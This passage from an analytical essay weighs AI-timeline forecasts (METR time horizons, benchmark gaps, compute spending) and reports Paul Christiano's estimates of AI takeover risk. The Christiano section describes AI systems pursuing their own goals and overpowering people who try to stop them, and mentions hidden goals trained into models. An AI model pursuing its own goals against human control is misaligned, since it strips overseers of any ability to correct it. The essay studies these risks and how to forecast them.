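The group's earlier forecasts relied on a different trend, METR's time horizon. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the time people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated that the horizon doubles every four to four and a half months. To turn this into a date, they had to decide what horizon would amount to automating software engineering. Kokotajlo lowered the required horizon, at 80 percent reliability, from three years to one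 because a new model impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings, which moves the forecast date just over six months earlier.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledged in August that it was unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough. Moravec's forecasts about robots had the same problem.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that, between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any more difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

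A bigger worry is that the test tasks may be unlike real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 percent success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons double every four months, real work would lag the benchmarks by about 20 months. Naam finds that the gap is widening. If so, the lag would be longer and no fixed correction would work.

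So the trend is real, but its implications for open-ended research are uncertain. Lifland's group and Kapoor's also disagree most usefully on this point. Kapoor and his colleagues will have been wrong about the chasm if expert reviewers start accepting in 2027 papers that AI agents produce by themselves. If time horizons keep doubling while reviewers keep rejecting such papers, the 2027 forecast will look much weaker.

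### Christiano on takeover

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, helped invent the method of training models from human feedback, and recently joined OpenAI's board. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano said in lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run the world, and people who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military.

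In an interview published by Patel (2026), Paul Christiano gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He put the risk of takeover in that year nearer to 10 percent than 1 percent, and significantly higher if developers take no precautions that would slow them much.

Christiano's claim about timing is clear, but it combines two predictions. If a takeover requires superintelligence first, his figures for the fastest path imply that superintelligence would lead to a takeover well over 30 percent of the time. The one-in-three figure rests largely on the same trends as the 2027 forecast and has the same weaknesses. The other prediction is about whether people could control a superintelligent system, which no trend measures directly. Christiano argues that training can't reliably give models the goals developers intend, and that a company that tried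 to delay a dangerous system might find that somebody had leaked or stolen it.

His record gives some reason to listen to him. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as having long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe, so he has changed his mind. He has also underestimated how fast AI would progress. In 2022 he gave an AI an 8 percent chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent. Neither fact shows that he is right about control. The Forecasting Research Institute checked its 2022 tournament and found that people who worried about extinction were about as accurate on short-term questions as people who didn't.

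Waiting will not settle the matter quickly either. Suppose somebody is evenly split between Christiano's 10 percent for the coming year and a sceptic's 1 percent. If the year passes without a takeover, the chance that Christiano's figure was the better one is

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99) ≈ 0.48.

A quiet year would therefore be almost no evidence against Christiano. Whether superintelligence arrives is more informative. If the sceptic gives that a 2 percent chance and it doesn't happen in a year of full-speed development, the same calculation leaves Christiano with about 0.40. Evidence about control would be better still, such as whether developers can find and remove a hidden goal that another team has trained into a model.

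### Where the comparison with the 1980s breaks down

Forecasters now find out about their mistakes much sooner. Moravec revised his dates about once a decade, whereas Kokotajlo's middle estimate for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. Faster feedback should make forecasters better, at least over short periods, and it gives everyone else a record to check. It can also lead many forecasters to change their dates at the same time. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz 2026) collects reactions from many forecasters who reconsidered their dates in response to the METR report, so their new dates do not independently confirm one another.

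The trend also depends on different resources now. In the 1980s researchers could wait for computers to get cheaper, but much of the growth now comes from spending more. If training computation grows 3.6-fold a year, as Alexander estimates, while chips double in value for money every two and a half years, spending has to grow about 2.7-fold a year. At that rate, spending on a training run would rise from $1 billion to about $150 billion in five years. Power stations also take years to build, and Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that developers would exhaust the stock of public text written by people between 2026 and 2032. Lifland and Kokotajlo themselves expected growth in training computation to slow. Any forecast that extends the curve past that point needs a reason, such as AI that makes research cheaper.

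Commercial stakes already existed in 1988, but the theorists who dominated the argument mostly risked their reputations. In 2026 LeCun has a company based on the alternative to language models, and Anthropic decides which evidence about its own acceleration the public sees. People with such interests do not always take the expected position. Christiano sits on OpenAI's board, yet he wants AI companies to pause part of their research. It still helps to check how much of a forecast depends on evidence that an interested party controls.

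Some forecasts also affect the events they predict. Christiano and Lifland's group both made their forecasts conditional on no deliberate slowdown, and both want a slowdown. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists reports from the end of November that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model and adding a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement. If such measures grow, the conditions will not be met and nobody will be able to score the original forecasts.

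A bank that wrongly dismissed neural networks in 1990 kept paying people to read checks for a few more years. Someone who wrongly dismisses Christiano's warning may have no chance to correct the mistake, so it makes sense to act on the warning at a much lower probability than one would need to call it right. But the size of the harm does not make it more likely, and a long pause would delay real benefits. It is therefore more useful to ask which precautions would be worth taking even at a sceptic's estimate of the risk.

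### Whether today's sceptics are in the same position

The fact that sceptics were wrong about neural networks before does not show that they are wrong now. Sceptics have been right about other approaches to AI. Hubert Dreyfus was right about symbolic AI, and people who doubted the Fifth Generation project or Cyc were right too. The sceptics in this report look bad partly because the report covers a method that worked.

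Today's sceptics also have better evidence. Minsky and Papert had to guess how large networks would behave by looking at tiny ones. Kapoor and his colleagues tested some of the most capable systems on the task in dispute, and a failure there is much stronger evidence than a slow run on XOR. LeCun has spent his career making networks work, and he could be right that they need a different kind of training even though Minsky was wrong that they needed a different design.

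Evidence of neural networks' limits can go out of date quickly, as the old debate shows. A limit measured on one model may not apply to the next, and new models now come out every few months. A sceptic who has named a task and keeps testing new models on it will notice when a limit no longer applies.
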